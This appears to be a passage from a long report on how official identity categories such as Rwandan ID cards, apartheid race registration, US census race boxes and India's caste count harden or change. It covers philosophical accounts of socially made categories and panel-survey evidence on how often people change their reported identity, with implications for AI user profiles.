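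The cards were also useful to people who opposed Tutsi rule. In 1957 a group of Hutu intellectuals published a manifesto against the Tutsi hold on office and education. They objected to removing the labels from identity papers, because without the labels nobody could prove the inequality with statistics. After independence in 1962, Hutu-led governments kept the cards and used them to limit the number of Tutsi in schools and jobs. In 1994 Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Men at roadblocks demanded identity cards and killed many people whose cards were marked "Tutsi".

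The cards explain why moving from one group to the other became so difficult, and how strangers could identify each other in a town or on a road, better than they explain the genocide itself. Forced labour and the Belgian policy on chiefs had already made the labels matter, and the genocide took place during a civil war, under leaders who feared losing power. In the countryside, killers often knew their victims and needed no document. Some people with Hutu cards were killed because the men at the roadblock thought they looked Tutsi.

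The government that took power after the genocide removed ethnicity from identity cards and later passed laws against "divisionism" and "genocide ideology". It presents these laws as protection against another genocide, while human rights groups say officials have used them against critics. Rwandans still know the categories. But as the 1957 manifesto warned, it is hard to show whether one group is doing better than the other without official statistics on either.

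### Race classification in apartheid South Africa

South Africa was segregated long before it had a race register. A 1913 law, for example, stopped Africans from buying land in most of the country. But different laws defined race differently, as the historian Deborah Posel explains in *Race as Common Sense* (2001). The same person could therefore count as Coloured (of mixed ancestry) for one purpose and as Native for another.

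South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 gave each person a single racial entry: White, Coloured or Native. Officials later subdivided the groups. The law defined a White person as someone who obviously looked White or whom others generally accepted as White, not by a biological test, and reputation could outweigh looks. Posel argues that this vagueness made the system workable, because officials could rely on what they took to be common sense about how people of each race lived. The entry determined where a person could live, whom they could marry and which schools and jobs were open to them.

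In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied people who did not fit the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Officials looked at skin and hair, asked about friends and habits, and sometimes pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it fell out. They could put members of one family in different groups. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on people whose classification conflicts with the course of their lives.

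Sandra Laing's parents were both White, but in 1966 her school expelled her because of how she looked, and officials reclassified her as Coloured. The next year Parliament gave descent more weight in the law, and she became legally White again. As an adult she asked to be reclassified as Coloured because her own children were not White. Such changes were routine and left the categories themselves intact. In 1985 officials reclassified about 700 Coloured people as White and about 250 Black people as Coloured, but no Black person as White.

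The main rival explanation is that land, wages and policing kept the groups apart, and that the register was only a tool for enforcing this separation. This explains well why racial inequality existed before 1950 and outlived the Act, which Parliament repealed in 1991. It does not explain why people like Laing had to live under one label everywhere, when earlier laws had allowed a person to have several.

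The register also produced a pattern that could easily mislead a value-learning system. A system that inferred neighbourhood preferences from where people rented homes in 1975 would have found race an excellent predictor of them, but the law stopped most people from living anywhere else. A category can predict behaviour reliably because a government enforces it, and still reveal very little about what its members want.

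South Africa still uses much the same racial categories as apartheid did, but now to measure and correct the inequality apartheid left. Under the employment equity law, employees state their own race on a form. If an employee refuses, the employer may rely on existing and historical data instead. Supporters say the country cannot measure progress without the categories, while opponents say the law preserves apartheid's way of thinking.

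### The changing race boxes of the US census

The United States has recorded race in every census since 1790, but the question has differed in some way every decade (Jensen and Jones, *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity*). The 1930 census listed "Mexican" as a race, whereas the full census had no formal question about Hispanic origin until 1980. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall, 2018) traces the census categories for people of mixed Black and White ancestry. Census takers used "mulatto" in 1870 and 1880, and in 1890 they added "quadroon" for a person with one Black grandparent. The 1900 census dropped both terms. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920 and disappeared in 1930, when the census adopted the rule that any African ancestry made a person "Negro".

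These boxes help test the idea that recording a category makes it more fixed. "Quadroon" was an official category, with instructions and published counts, but it left almost no trace. Segregation law mostly classified people as White or Black, so being a quadroon brought no separate rights. Courts, schools and landlords enforced the boundary between Black and White every day, and it lasted through every redesign of the form.

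Changes to the census form can also look like changes in the population. The share of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020 (Contreras, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, 2026). The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to better question design, coding and processing, along with real demographic change. Paul Starr and Christina Pao, in *The Multiracial Complication* (2024), call the rise largely a statistical illusion. The 2020 form invited people to write in their origins beside the race they had ticked. If someone ticked only "White" but wrote in a Latin American country, the bureau's software could add "Some Other Race" and count that person as multiracial.

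Starr and Pao object that this confuses where a person's family came from with how the person identifies. The bureau argues that the written answers contain real information that its older methods discarded. Some people also changed their own answers between censuses. A model trained on the published totals would learn only that the multiracial population had more than tripled.

The next set of boxes is now in doubt. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the race and ethnicity categories for federal agencies, which, as the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) explains, is meant to keep their data comparable. In March 2024 OMB combined the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin and added a category for people of Middle Eastern and North African descent, who had previously counted as White. The new standards remain officially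 in force, but the changes are late:

- In September 2025, OMB (2025) extended the deadlines for agency plans and for full compliance, which now falls in September 2029.
- In December 2025, an official confirmed that the administration might not use the new categories at all, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported.
- In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans.
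- The Census Bureau has also dropped the new questions from its large 2027 household survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

In September 2026 the bureau proposed a much larger change, which would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count exists to divide seats in Congress among the states and should be "colorblind". The government also says a shorter form would protect privacy and more people would answer it. Critics quoted by Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered*, reply that researchers need the data to see which communities are getting sick, and the ACLU (2026) says courts need it to enforce the Voting Rights Act. One analysis of 52,424 public comments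 found 86% against the overall proposal, though commenters are not a random sample of the public. The comment period closed on 2 November. The administration must send Congress its list of question topics by April 2027, and NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) expects legal challenges.

Dropping the question would not necessarily stop the government from classifying people. Contreras notes that the bureau could take race from other government records and hasn't explained whether these would replace people's own answers. Civil rights groups object that officials would then have more power to decide a person's race. Under this reform, which its supporters call colour-blind, people might no longer choose their own label and might never see the one that replaces it.

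### A legal definition of sex

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that defines sex as male or female, fixed at conception and unchangeable, and requires federal agencies to apply this definition to identity documents. The State Department had allowed some people to change the sex on their passports since 1992, at first only with medical evidence and more recently by their own choice. Under the order, it had to print the sex recorded at birth.

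Supporters say the order restores a plain biological meaning that the law needs for prisons, shelters and sport. Opponents say it denies transgender people documents that match their lives and deals poorly with people whose chromosomes and anatomy don't match. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government enforce the passport rule while a lawsuit continued. The majority compared listing sex at birth to listing country of birth, saying that in both cases the government merely attests to a historical fact. The dissenting justices stressed that a mismatched passport can expose its holder to harassment.

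Other legislatures have done the opposite. In 2012 Argentina's Congress let adults change their registered sex by declaration, without a doctor's approval. These governments disagree about whether a person's category can change, and each has settled the question by defining the category in law. The immediate problem for anyone training a model on official records is that the "sex" column can contain a birth record in one country or year and a person's own statement in another.

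### India's new caste count

After independence, India stopped counting most castes in its census but continued to count the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have the strongest constitutional claims to reserved places in education and public jobs. The 2027 census will count all castes again. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) reports that the cabinet made the decision in April 2025 and that the count began in snow-bound areas in September 2026, with the rest of the country to follow in 2027. The headline's "first time" is accurate only for the period since independence, because British censuses had always recorded caste.

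The dispute is now about how India's 2027 census should record caste. Enumerators will write down whatever caste name a person gives, but critics want them to choose from a list. Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, told Ranjan (2026, *Census 2027*) that India has over four million castes and sub-castes, and that officials could not sort the answers to a 2011 survey that also had no list. Sen would have preferred four boxes. In *Census 2027 will count caste*, Baudh (2026) warns that the data will be unusable for the groups the count was supposed to make visible. The New Indian Express reports in *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027* (2026) that on 28 October the Supreme Court refused to order a list for the Other Backward Classes, a large set of disadvantaged castes, calling it a matter of policy.

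Whoever writes such a menu has to decide which names are spellings of one caste and which are separate castes, as British officials did. Free text postpones that decision and keeps what people said. The label "Other Backward Classes" is harder to interpret because, as Sharma (2026) explains in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, it is an administrative category that governments built partly from castes. A community on one state's list may be missing from a neighbouring state's.

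Reserved places depend on these categories, so the Supreme Court has also asked how officials will detect false claims (Hindustan Times, *SC seeks caste verification SOP under Census*, 2026). Stricter checks would protect the people the benefits are for, but they would also move the census from recording what people say about themselves towards recording what they can prove. Chandramouli (2026), in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census*, wants legislation to govern how officials collect the data and who may use it.

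### Which features do the hardening, and which does a user profile share?

Comparing the three famous cases with "quadroon" suggests that counting people in a category is not enough to harden it. The most rigid labels were on records that stayed with a named person from place to place and were used to decide what that person was allowed to do. Three cases cannot establish a cause, though, particularly since historians chose them because the categories hardened.

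| Feature | Indian censuses to 1931 | Rwandan identity card | South African register | AI user profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one box per person | Yes, but names changed between counts | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Follows a named person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least within one product |
| Passes from parent to child | By family report | Yes | Often | No |
| Decides legal rights | Only through other laws | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
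| Open to correction | By petition from a whole caste | Rarely | By application | Depends on the product |

A user profile shares the second feature most clearly. It lacks the force of law, which probably mattered most, although that could change if an employer or insurer used the same profile. It can also be harder for the user to see than a Rwandan identity card, which its holder could read.

Other people often choose the categories in a person's profile. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that companies in rich Western countries impose their social categories on the workers who label training data, many of whom live elsewhere, and that models then learn these categories as fixed. Developers may add to the problem by treating every category alike. Wang (2025) points out in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that age changes predictably and gender unpredictably,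 while race usually stays the same but depends on context. Developers can therefore easily update an old record of someone's age, but not of their gender.

Deleting the categories has drawbacks too, as Rwanda's missing statistics show. Benthall describes the same dilemma in machine learning. A system that uses racial labels reinforces them, but one that ignores them can reproduce racial inequality unnoticed. The paper proposes detecting segregation directly from data on where people live and whom they know, then correcting for it without assigning anyone a race. This suits a system that uses a city's housing data better than a chat assistant, which usually has little information about a user's neighbours. An assistant can at least leave the field blank when a user declines to answer, instead of filling it in from older records as a South African employer may.

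## Philosophical accounts of how a category can be both made by people and real

Most philosophers who study the question think a category can be real even if governments make it more rigid by recording it. They accept that people can create a category and that its members may then really differ from everyone else. They disagree about whether membership is a trait, a way of understanding oneself, a position in society or a status that other people assign.

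### Hacking's looping effect

Ian Hacking made his argument in "Making Up People" (1986) and developed it in "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995). It has four steps:

1. Experts introduce a classification of people.
2. The people it describes learn of it, or notice that others now treat them differently.
3. They act under it, either by living up to it or by resisting it.
4. Because they have changed, the old description no longer fits, and the experts must revise it.

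The revised description can then start the process again.

*Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006) retells Hacking's fullest case, multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy patients, who at first had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, because drawing out more of these "alters" had become part of the therapy. Psychiatrists blamed forgotten sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients recovered memories that fit this explanation. Television talk shows spread the idea, and therapists took weekend courses on it. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for "splits" as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited a bar for splits. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have a full set of separate personalities, and new patients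 no longer came in with them.

Hacking argued that in 1955, before the diagnosis of multiple personality spread, being a multiple "was not a way to be a person", because nobody understood themselves or dealt with their family and employer in those terms. By 1985 people did, and this change is all he meant by "making up people". He thought it pointless to argue about whether multiple personalities existed in 1955, and offered this as a claim both sides could accept. Believers say they did exist but doctors missed them, while sceptics say there were none then or in 1985.

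He got a different result when he asked the same questions about what people then called high-functioning autism. He thought it would be absurd to say that no such people existed in 1950. But they could not yet understand themselves in that way, because the idea arose only after some children with an autism diagnosis had grown up and acquired skills that nobody had expected of them. A trait can therefore be much older than the identity people build around it. Boswell and Halperin could both have accepted this about men who desired men.

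Hacking later made a stronger claim, that the things social scientists study are always "on the move". In *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, Tsou (2025) disputes both this claim and the idea that looping rules out reliable predictions about people. Tsou finds the 1995 paper more cautious because Hacking limited the argument there to classifications specific to a particular time and place. Hacking admitted that short-lived illnesses like multiple personality were "easy cases" for his argument. Multiple personality shows that looping happens, but it gives little evidence of how fast looping would change a category like gender, which isn't centred on clinical treatment.

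### Whether looping sets human categories apart

Philosophers use "natural kind" for a grouping found in nature, such as gold or tigers, that supports scientific explanation and prediction. Hacking argued in his earlier work that categories of people could not be natural kinds because people, unlike copper, respond to being classified. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, replied that classification changes plants and animals too. Growers hide marijuana in attics and wardrobes because it is illegal, so the plants look different. Breeders use prize-winning sheep as breeding stock, so later sheep resemble the winners.

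Hacking answered that people change because they are aware of how they are classified. Cooper accepts that this sets people apart but asks why it should matter so much, since only bacteria respond to antibiotics and nobody concludes from this that bacteria are not natural kinds.

Cooper distinguishes ideas that change people from ideas that change only how people are seen, which answers the objection that anything dependent on ideas is subjective. A woman who loses weight after seeing pictures of an ideal figure has herself changed. The first Miss World looks plump in old photographs only because viewers' taste has changed. Multiple personality resembles the first case, since other patients started barking after patients with animal personalities appeared on talk shows.

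*Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2009) adds the example of dogs. Some 15,000 years ago, people began to treat certain wolves as tamer than others. They bred the tame ones, got still tamer animals, and eventually needed new words for them, such as "golden retriever". The animals did not need to understand any of this. Hacking had dismissed a similar example by saying that a vaccine, rather than our words, kills tuberculosis bacteria. But words alone did not produce 17 personalities either. Therapists had to treat patients according to the diagnosis, and some patients knew little of the theory behind it.

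Khalidi then argues that if a category had to be independent of human thought to count as real, wolves and boron would be real but dogs and roentgenium, an element that physicists make by fusing bismuth and nickel in an accelerator, would not. Khalidi suggests that, unless someone finds a better test, we should call a category real if we need it to explain and predict things.

Cooper and Khalidi argue more convincingly about natural kinds, but Hacking's worry still matters in practice for a value-learning system. Cooper says that if human categories did change unusually fast, they would still be natural kinds, just not very useful ones, and engineers care about usefulness. Khalidi's point about awareness also applies to hidden user profiles. Suppose a system guesses that a girl has no interest in engineering and never shows her a course in it. She may grow up uninterested, and the guess will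 look correct, even though she never knew about it.

### How looping can hold a category still

In the girl's case, looping leaves a category more settled than before. This possibility is central to Ron Mallon's 2016 book, *The Construction of Human Kinds*. In a review of the same title, Root explains that once a society has a role for a kind of person, people in that role tend to look and act as it requires. They come to share a cluster of features that can last long enough for scientists to study and make predictions from.

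Categories shape people mainly through shared expectations. If everyone knows that everyone else expects boys not to cry, a boy who cries will suffer for it. Fewer boys then cry in public, and the expectation seems to describe what boys are like. Mallon also thinks that people readily imagine a hidden essence behind such differences, which would help explain why beliefs about race persist despite contrary evidence. *The looping effects of psychological theories* (2025) finds that people who learn about a psychological theory may resist it, as with techniques of persuasion, or adopt it and make it truer, as with memory aids.

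In *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, Tsou argues against Mallon that categories support predictions when biological mechanisms hold their features together. Apartheid is hard to reconcile with this as a general rule, because the law made race a good predictor of where people lived. But Tsou does identify a weakness in such predictions, which is that they hold only while something enforces the pattern behind them.

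Both kinds of mechanism can also operate in the same category. Laimann (2020) argues in *Capricious Kinds* that categories that join an underlying kind to a social status are especially hard to understand scientifically. "Woman", as most people use the word, is a plausible example. A pattern that a system finds among women could come from bodies or from how society treats people with those bodies. The system cannot determine which from the pattern alone, so it cannot predict how long the pattern will last.

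### Haslanger on position and Ásta on treatment

Sally Haslanger defines gender and race by social status alone. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, does not ask what people ordinarily mean by "woman". She asks which concept would best help to explain and fight injustice. On her definition, a person is a woman if three things are true:

- People regularly see or imagine her as having bodily features that suggest a female role in reproduction.
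- The dominant beliefs of her society mark people with those features as suited to positions that are in fact subordinate.
- This helps to keep her subordinate in at least one respect, such as pay or legal rights.

Haslanger's definition of a man replaces female features with male ones and subordination with privilege. She defines race similarly. A group becomes a race when people take its members' looks as evidence of ancestry in some region and rank them above or below others on that basis. Italian and Irish Americans once formed races in this sense and no longer do, although their ancestry has not changed.

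These definitions concern only social position. Haslanger keeps sex as a separate, physical category, and she accepts that a female whom nobody subordinates is not a woman in her sense. She hopes that one day there will be no more women, though there will still be females. Haslanger reports the philosopher Jennifer Saul's objection that the definitions are neither semantically nor politically useful. Alex Byrne argued in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020) that the ordinary meaning of "woman" is the biological one. That is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't refute a proposal to use the word differently. Katharine Jenkins pointed out in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that the definition excludes trans women whom other people do not see as female, a problem that Haslanger's own aims make more pressing. Jenkins proposed two concepts, one for gender as a social class and one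 for gender as an identity.

The Icelandic philosopher Ásta drops the requirement of a hierarchy. In *Categories We Live By* (2018), she argues that other people confer social categories on us, much as an umpire's call makes a pitch a strike. Officials do this through explicit acts, such as issuing a licence, which give a person rights and duties. Ordinary people do it through their attitudes and behaviour, which affect what a person can do without others objecting. Both are trying to detect some other feature, which Ásta calls the base property, but a person who lacks it still receives the status if others believe they have it.

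The status can change within an afternoon. Ásta cites the performance artist Guillermo Gómez-Peña's account of crossing San Francisco. In Chinatown people took him for a tourist from Argentina, in the Castro he was an older gay man, and in the financial district he was nobody. Ásta distinguishes the place someone stably occupies in a setting from the place they identify with, and the two can conflict.

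In *The Stability of Social Categories*, Roth (2021) objects that if categories depend this heavily on context, it is unclear why anyone should take them seriously. Roth thinks base properties keep categories stable. Calling plastic beads food doesn't make them nourishing, and a police uniform is useful only if everyone can recognise it. Another difficulty is that some social facts don't need anyone to confer them. An economy can be in recession before anyone notices, and a family can be poor while all its neighbours believe it is rich, so Ásta's account describes class less well than it describes how landlords and clerks sort people.

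### The realist case: sex, ancestry and attraction

Realists hold that at least some identity labels refer to differences that existed before the labels. Sex is their strongest example. Animals that produce eggs and animals that produce sperm existed long before there were people to name them. Some human bodies do not fit neatly into either group, but that does not make the difference between eggs and sperm a convention.

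Ancestry also exists whether or not a census records it. Haslanger (2013) lists as one challenge to her account Philip Kitcher and Robin Andreasen's view that race is both biological and social. Kitcher argues that groups can become biologically distinct because customs discourage people from marrying outside them. Indian castes fit this description, since centuries of marriage within the group left marks in people's DNA. This supports realism about ancestry, but not the belief that ancestry fixes a person's character or rank.

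Attraction is a harder case. In *The Mismeasure of Desire* (1999), the philosopher and legal scholar Edward Stein argued that a person's sexual orientation depends on their dispositions, meaning whom they would desire and sleep with if nothing stood in the way, rather than on what they do or what they call themselves. On this view, a married man who has never acted on his desire for men, and has no word for it, could have the same orientation as a gay man today.

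This gives realists a pattern that persists as the labels change, but Stein did not think it settled the matter. He imagined a country called Zomnia, where people care about sleeping positions as much as people here care about sexual orientation. Its people really do differ in how they sleep, but they might be wrong to think that sleeping position marks out deep types of human being, and their scientists might never find a gene for it. Stein treated it as an open scientific question whether sexual orientation is like that. The Roman *cinaedus* suggests a further difficulty, because Romans defined that category by masculinity rather than by whom a man desired.

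### Why "constructed" does not mean unreal or easy to change

US senators and dollar bills are social constructions, but they still exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) distinguishes two ways in which people construct things. They may cause something to exist or shape its typical features, as therapists did with multiple personality. Or their thoughts and practices may be part of what the thing is, just as a gathering is a cocktail party only if the people there consider it one. Things constructed in either way can affect people's lives as much as anything in nature does.

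It is more plausible that people could undo the categories they have made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Esa Díaz-León's argument that if social practices are part of what a category is, changing the practices will automatically change the category. This may be right, but it doesn't show that the practices are easy to change, since one person cannot withdraw from a role while everybody else still expects it of them.

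Even if everyone gave up a practice at once, its effects could remain. If all Americans stopped classifying one another by race tomorrow, families whom earlier rules had kept from buying houses would still have less to leave their children. Mallon (2020), in *Structurally-Constituted Human Kinds*, suggests that such lasting material effects may be part of what race is, but admits that this has counterintuitive consequences. For instance, race could continue to exist after people stopped believing in it.

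People also confuse "constructed" with "chosen", which Stein carefully distinguished. People made Portuguese, for example, and nobody is born speaking it, but an adult who grew up with it cannot decide to stop understanding it. Similarly, if sexual orientation turned out to be a constructed category, it would not follow that anyone could choose whom to desire.

### Why "natural" does not mean fixed

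Body weight is a physical fact, yet experts have moved the boundaries of "overweight" more than once. The London Review of Books essay gives two definitions. In 1903 American insurance bodies counted people as overweight if they weighed more than the average insured person of the same age, height and sex. In 1998 the World Health Organisation drew the line at a body mass index of 25 (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). A man who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms has an index of 80 / 1.75² ≈ 26.1, so he is overweight by the 1998 rule. By the 1903 rule, whether he is overweight depends on how much comparable policyholders weigh, so he could stop being overweight if they gained weight.

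What a natural trait predicts can also change. Blood group is a biological trait, and many people in Japan believe that it reveals personality. Sakamoto and Yamazaki (2004), in *Blood-Typical Personality Stereotypes and Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied Japanese surveys from 1978 to 1988, when the idea was spreading, and found that people's descriptions of their own personalities moved towards the stereotypes for their blood groups. A model trained on the later surveys could use blood group to predict how people describe themselves, but it would be a mistake to apply those predictions in Brazil. Similarly, what Lúcia's sex predicted about the work she wanted changed between 1980 and 2010, even though her sex stayed the same.

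### What each account would have a system store

The woman who moved from Recife to Boston in 2000 would have a different record under each account. A realist would store her ancestry, which did not change when she moved. A doctor might need it, though testing for a particular gene would be better than guessing from ancestry. On Hacking's account, the system should store *parda* because that is how she understands herself, and it should include the date and place because *parda* may not be a way to be a person in Boston.

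A clerk counts a Brazilian woman who has moved to Boston as Hispanic. On Haslanger's account, a value-learning system would need to know her social position, meaning whether people in Boston with her looks and presumed origins get worse jobs or housing. If Mallon is right, the answer may depend on policies that ended before she arrived. Following Ásta, the system would instead note how particular people treat her in particular settings. A landlord may treat her as a foreigner, and other Brazilians in the city may treat her as neither Hispanic nor foreign.

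The entry the system needs depends on what the user asks. If she asks why landlords turn her down, how they see her matters more than what she calls herself, even if they are wrong about her. Her social position can explain why she looks only at cheap flats, but the system should not record this as a preference for them.

Most systems will have only the word she typed, *parda*. When her ancestry, her position or how others treat her matters, the system should ask her or look for evidence about Boston instead of inferring it from that word.

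## Surveys that follow the same people: how often they change categories

If 1,000 people stop calling themselves American Indian in the same decade that another 1,000 start, the census total stays the same. To measure how often people change categories, researchers therefore need at least two answers from each person. They use panel surveys, which return to the same people every few years, or link each person's records across censuses. In most such studies, between 3% and 7% of adults give a different answer about their race, ethnicity or sexual identity within about a decade. Teenagers and members of small groups change their answers far more often. But many people whose answers differ have not changed how they see themselves.

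### Race and ethnicity in linked census records

*America's Churning Races* (2014), a US Census Bureau working paper, is the largest study. It compared the linked 2000 and 2010 census answers of 162 million people. About 9.8 million of them, or 6.1%, had a different race or Hispanic-origin answer in 2010. Among people who were not Hispanic, only 3% of White, 6% of Black and 9% of Asian answers changed. Answers changed much more often among American Indians, Pacific Islanders, people who reported more than one race, and Hispanic people when they had to name a race. In many groups, about as many people joined as left, so the totals hid most of the movement. The linked records under-represent the groups that change most, and applying each group's rate to the whole population of 2000 raises the overall estimate to 8.3%.

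In *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared what 22.9 million adults answered about race and ethnicity in the 2010 census with their latest answers, up to 2019, in the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey. The answers differed for 6.9% of them. More than 98% of non-Hispanic White people gave the same answer again, as did 93% of Black and about 86% of Asian people. Of the non-Hispanic people who had reported several races, 36% later reported only White, including 40% of those born in the United States and 21% of immigrants. Adults born in the 1980s changed their answers more than twice as often as those born in the 1920s, and people with low incomes changed more often than richer people. The study leaves out anyone without a Social Security number, so it misses many recent immigrants. It also counts a switch from one multiracial answer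 to another as no change.

In England and Wales, the statistics office links the records of about 1% of the population across censuses. Simpson, Jivraj and Warren (2016), in *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*, found that 4.0% of the 419,000 people they could follow had changed ethnic group, twice the rate of the decade before. Almost 99% of White British people and 97% of Bangladeshi people kept their category, compared with 74% of White Irish people and 57% of those recorded as White and Black African. Of the people who answered "White Irish" in 2001, 90% of those born in Ireland gave the same answer in 2011, compared with 46% of those born in the UK.

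### Sexual identity

The best evidence on sexual identity in a whole population comes from Understanding Society, a British panel that asks people to choose between heterosexual, gay or lesbian, bisexual, other, and "prefer not to say". In *Sexual Orientation Identity Mobility in the United Kingdom*, Hu and Denier (2023) compared the answers that 22,673 people gave about six years apart and found that 6.6% had changed. The rate was 3.3% among people who first answered heterosexual, 16.1% among gay and lesbian people, 56.8% among bisexual people, and 85.4% among those who first answered "other". Most of the bisexual people who changed their answer moved to heterosexual.

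After adjusting for other characteristics, Hu and Denier estimated the rate at 15.5% for ethnic minorities and 5.0% for White people. It was highest among people under 25 and over 64. Many of the older people whose answers changed had declined to answer at first and later said they were heterosexual. Hu and Denier suggest that some may have understood the question better the second time.

Muraleetharan and Saunders (2025) followed the same panel to 2023 in *Understanding associations between sexual identity change and the mental health*. About 5.3% of the 25,141 people in their sample had changed the sexual identity they reported. This is lower than Hu and Denier's figure despite the longer period, partly because Muraleetharan and Saunders counted anyone who had answered only once as unchanged. Most adults had answered at most twice, so the survey would also miss someone who changed and changed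 back between answers.

Changes were less common in another adult panel. *Gender, Heteronormative Attitudes, and Sexual Identity Stability and Change* reports that 3.2% of about 10,000 people changed their sexual identity label between 2012 and 2016, and 4.1% did between 2016 and 2020. In each period, about 93% of lesbian and gay people kept their label, while between 30% and 39% of bisexual people switched to straight. *Mental health in sexual minorities*, a Finnish study, found that changes were rare among people who took part more than once.

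Panels can also help explain why a group is growing. *Population Trends and Individual Fluidity of Sexual Identity Among Stockholm County Residents* drew on surveys of 98,317 people. The share of residents who identified as bisexual rose from 1.6% in 2010 to 3.1% in 2021, but in the pooled cohort of people the study followed, it rose only from 1.1% to 1.6%. This suggests much of the growth came from younger people entering the population. In 2021, 12.0% of residents born after 1996 identified as homosexual or bisexual, compared with 3.4% of those born between 1965 and 1980.

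Young people change their answers more often. Campbell, Perales and Baxter (2020), in *Changes in Sexual Identity Labels in a Contemporary Cohort*, studied 16,870 young Australian women, who could also call themselves "mostly heterosexual". From one wave to the next, 19% changed their label, and 30.6% changed at least once over four waves. If every woman had the same 19% chance of changing at each of the three intervals, about 47% would have changed at least once (1 − 0.81³). The lower observed figure suggests that some women changed repeatedly while most never did. A system could therefore ask people who have changed their label before to confirm it again sooner.

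In *Sexual identity fluidity, identity management stress, and depression among sexual minority adolescents*, about 40% of participants changed their sexual identity label at least once in 18 months. This included 14% of those who first identified as gay and all of those who first identified as "questioning", a label few people expect to keep. The study recruited only sexual minorities, so these rates do not apply to teenagers in general.

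### Gender identity, religion and the rest of the world

Gender identity seems to change less often than sexual identity, though fewer panels ask about it. NORC's *Should you be re-asking sexual orientation and gender identity in your surveys?* reviewed an American panel's answers from 2014 to 2022. Among adults, 1.2% changed their gender identity and 3.7% their sexual orientation. Among teenagers, the figures were 9.6% and 14.4%. Gender identity appears to change even less in Understanding Society, where fewer than ten people in the sample Muraleetharan and Saunders used gave inconsistent answers. But that survey recorded only "male" or "female", so it could not show whether anyone came to identify as non-binary.

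Religious labels can change while religious life stays much the same. In *Secular and Liminal* (2010), Chaeyoon Lim, Carol Ann MacGregor and Robert Putnam used a panel that interviewed Americans twice, about a year apart. About 30% of those who reported no religion in the first interview named one in the second. A similar number moved the other way, so the total reporting no religion hardly changed, and those who switched reported little change in belief or practice. The Understanding Society data that Hu and Denier used recorded religion only once, at each person's first observation. They left religion out of their main analysis, noting that the share of people in England and Wales with no religion had risen from 25.2% to 37.2% between 2011 and 2021.

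All these panels come from rich countries, and the evidence from Brazil is less direct. For *Estimating the Stability of Census-Based Racial/Ethnic Classifications* (2004), José Alberto Magno de Carvalho, Charles Wood and Flávia Andrade could not link individuals between censuses, so they estimated how many people in each colour category in 1950 should still have been alive in 1980. The 1980 census counted far fewer people as *preto* (black) than they expected and more as *parda* (brown), which suggests that many people had moved between the two. A developer with users in Recife or Lagos has little basis for assuming that those users change categories at British or American rates.

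### How much of the change is error

Some people tick the wrong box. Suppose a question has two possible answers, nobody's true answer ever changes, and each person has a 2% chance of giving the wrong one in each wave. A person appears to change if exactly one of the two answers is wrong:

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9%

That is almost as much as all the change that Simpson and colleagues found in ten years.

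Random error also makes small groups look unstable. Suppose that 30,000 people in a million belong to a minority, and that 2% of each group give the wrong answer by mistake in each wave of a survey. In the first wave, 19,400 majority members are counted in the minority, along with 29,400 actual members. In the second wave, nearly all of those 19,400 give the right answer. About 40% of the minority then appear to have left, compared with 2% of the majority, even though nobody has changed category.

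This resembles the figures for bisexual people, but random error cannot explain the whole pattern. Random error would also put some straight people in the gay category by accident and return them to straight in the next wave. In the panel that ran from 2012 to 2020, only three people moved from lesbian or gay to straight over the first four years, and one over the next four, so careless answers must have been rare in that panel. People may still misunderstand "bisexual" or "other" more easily than "gay", which could account for some of the changes.

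Researchers can estimate error by repeating a question so soon that few people will really have changed. Interviewers did this in England and Wales two to five months after the 2011 census. Among adults who answered for themselves, 5.3% gave a different answer from the one on their census form. The figure was 4.3% when children were included and forms filled in by someone else were left out, still no lower than the 4.0% for a whole decade. Answering an interviewer instead of filling in a paper form probably caused some of the differences, but Anders and colleagues also found mismatches between American census and survey answers from the same year. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites a 1974 study in which a third of Americans reported a different racial or ethnic status after one year.

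From the British comparison, Simpson and colleagues estimated why people's recorded ethnic group had changed:

- **More than one box suited the person:** 38–53% of changes. They reached this figure by subtracting all the other causes, so it is the least certain.
- **The census office filled in a missing answer:** 19%.
- **The question had changed:** 10–15%.
- **Someone else filled in the form:** 10–15%.
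- **The person consciously changed identity:** 5–10%.

If the last estimate is right, only two to four people in a thousand consciously changed their ethnic identity in ten years. Far more changed their answer because more than one category could reasonably describe them. Someone with British and Indian grandparents, for example, might tick "Indian" on one form and "White and Asian" on the next.

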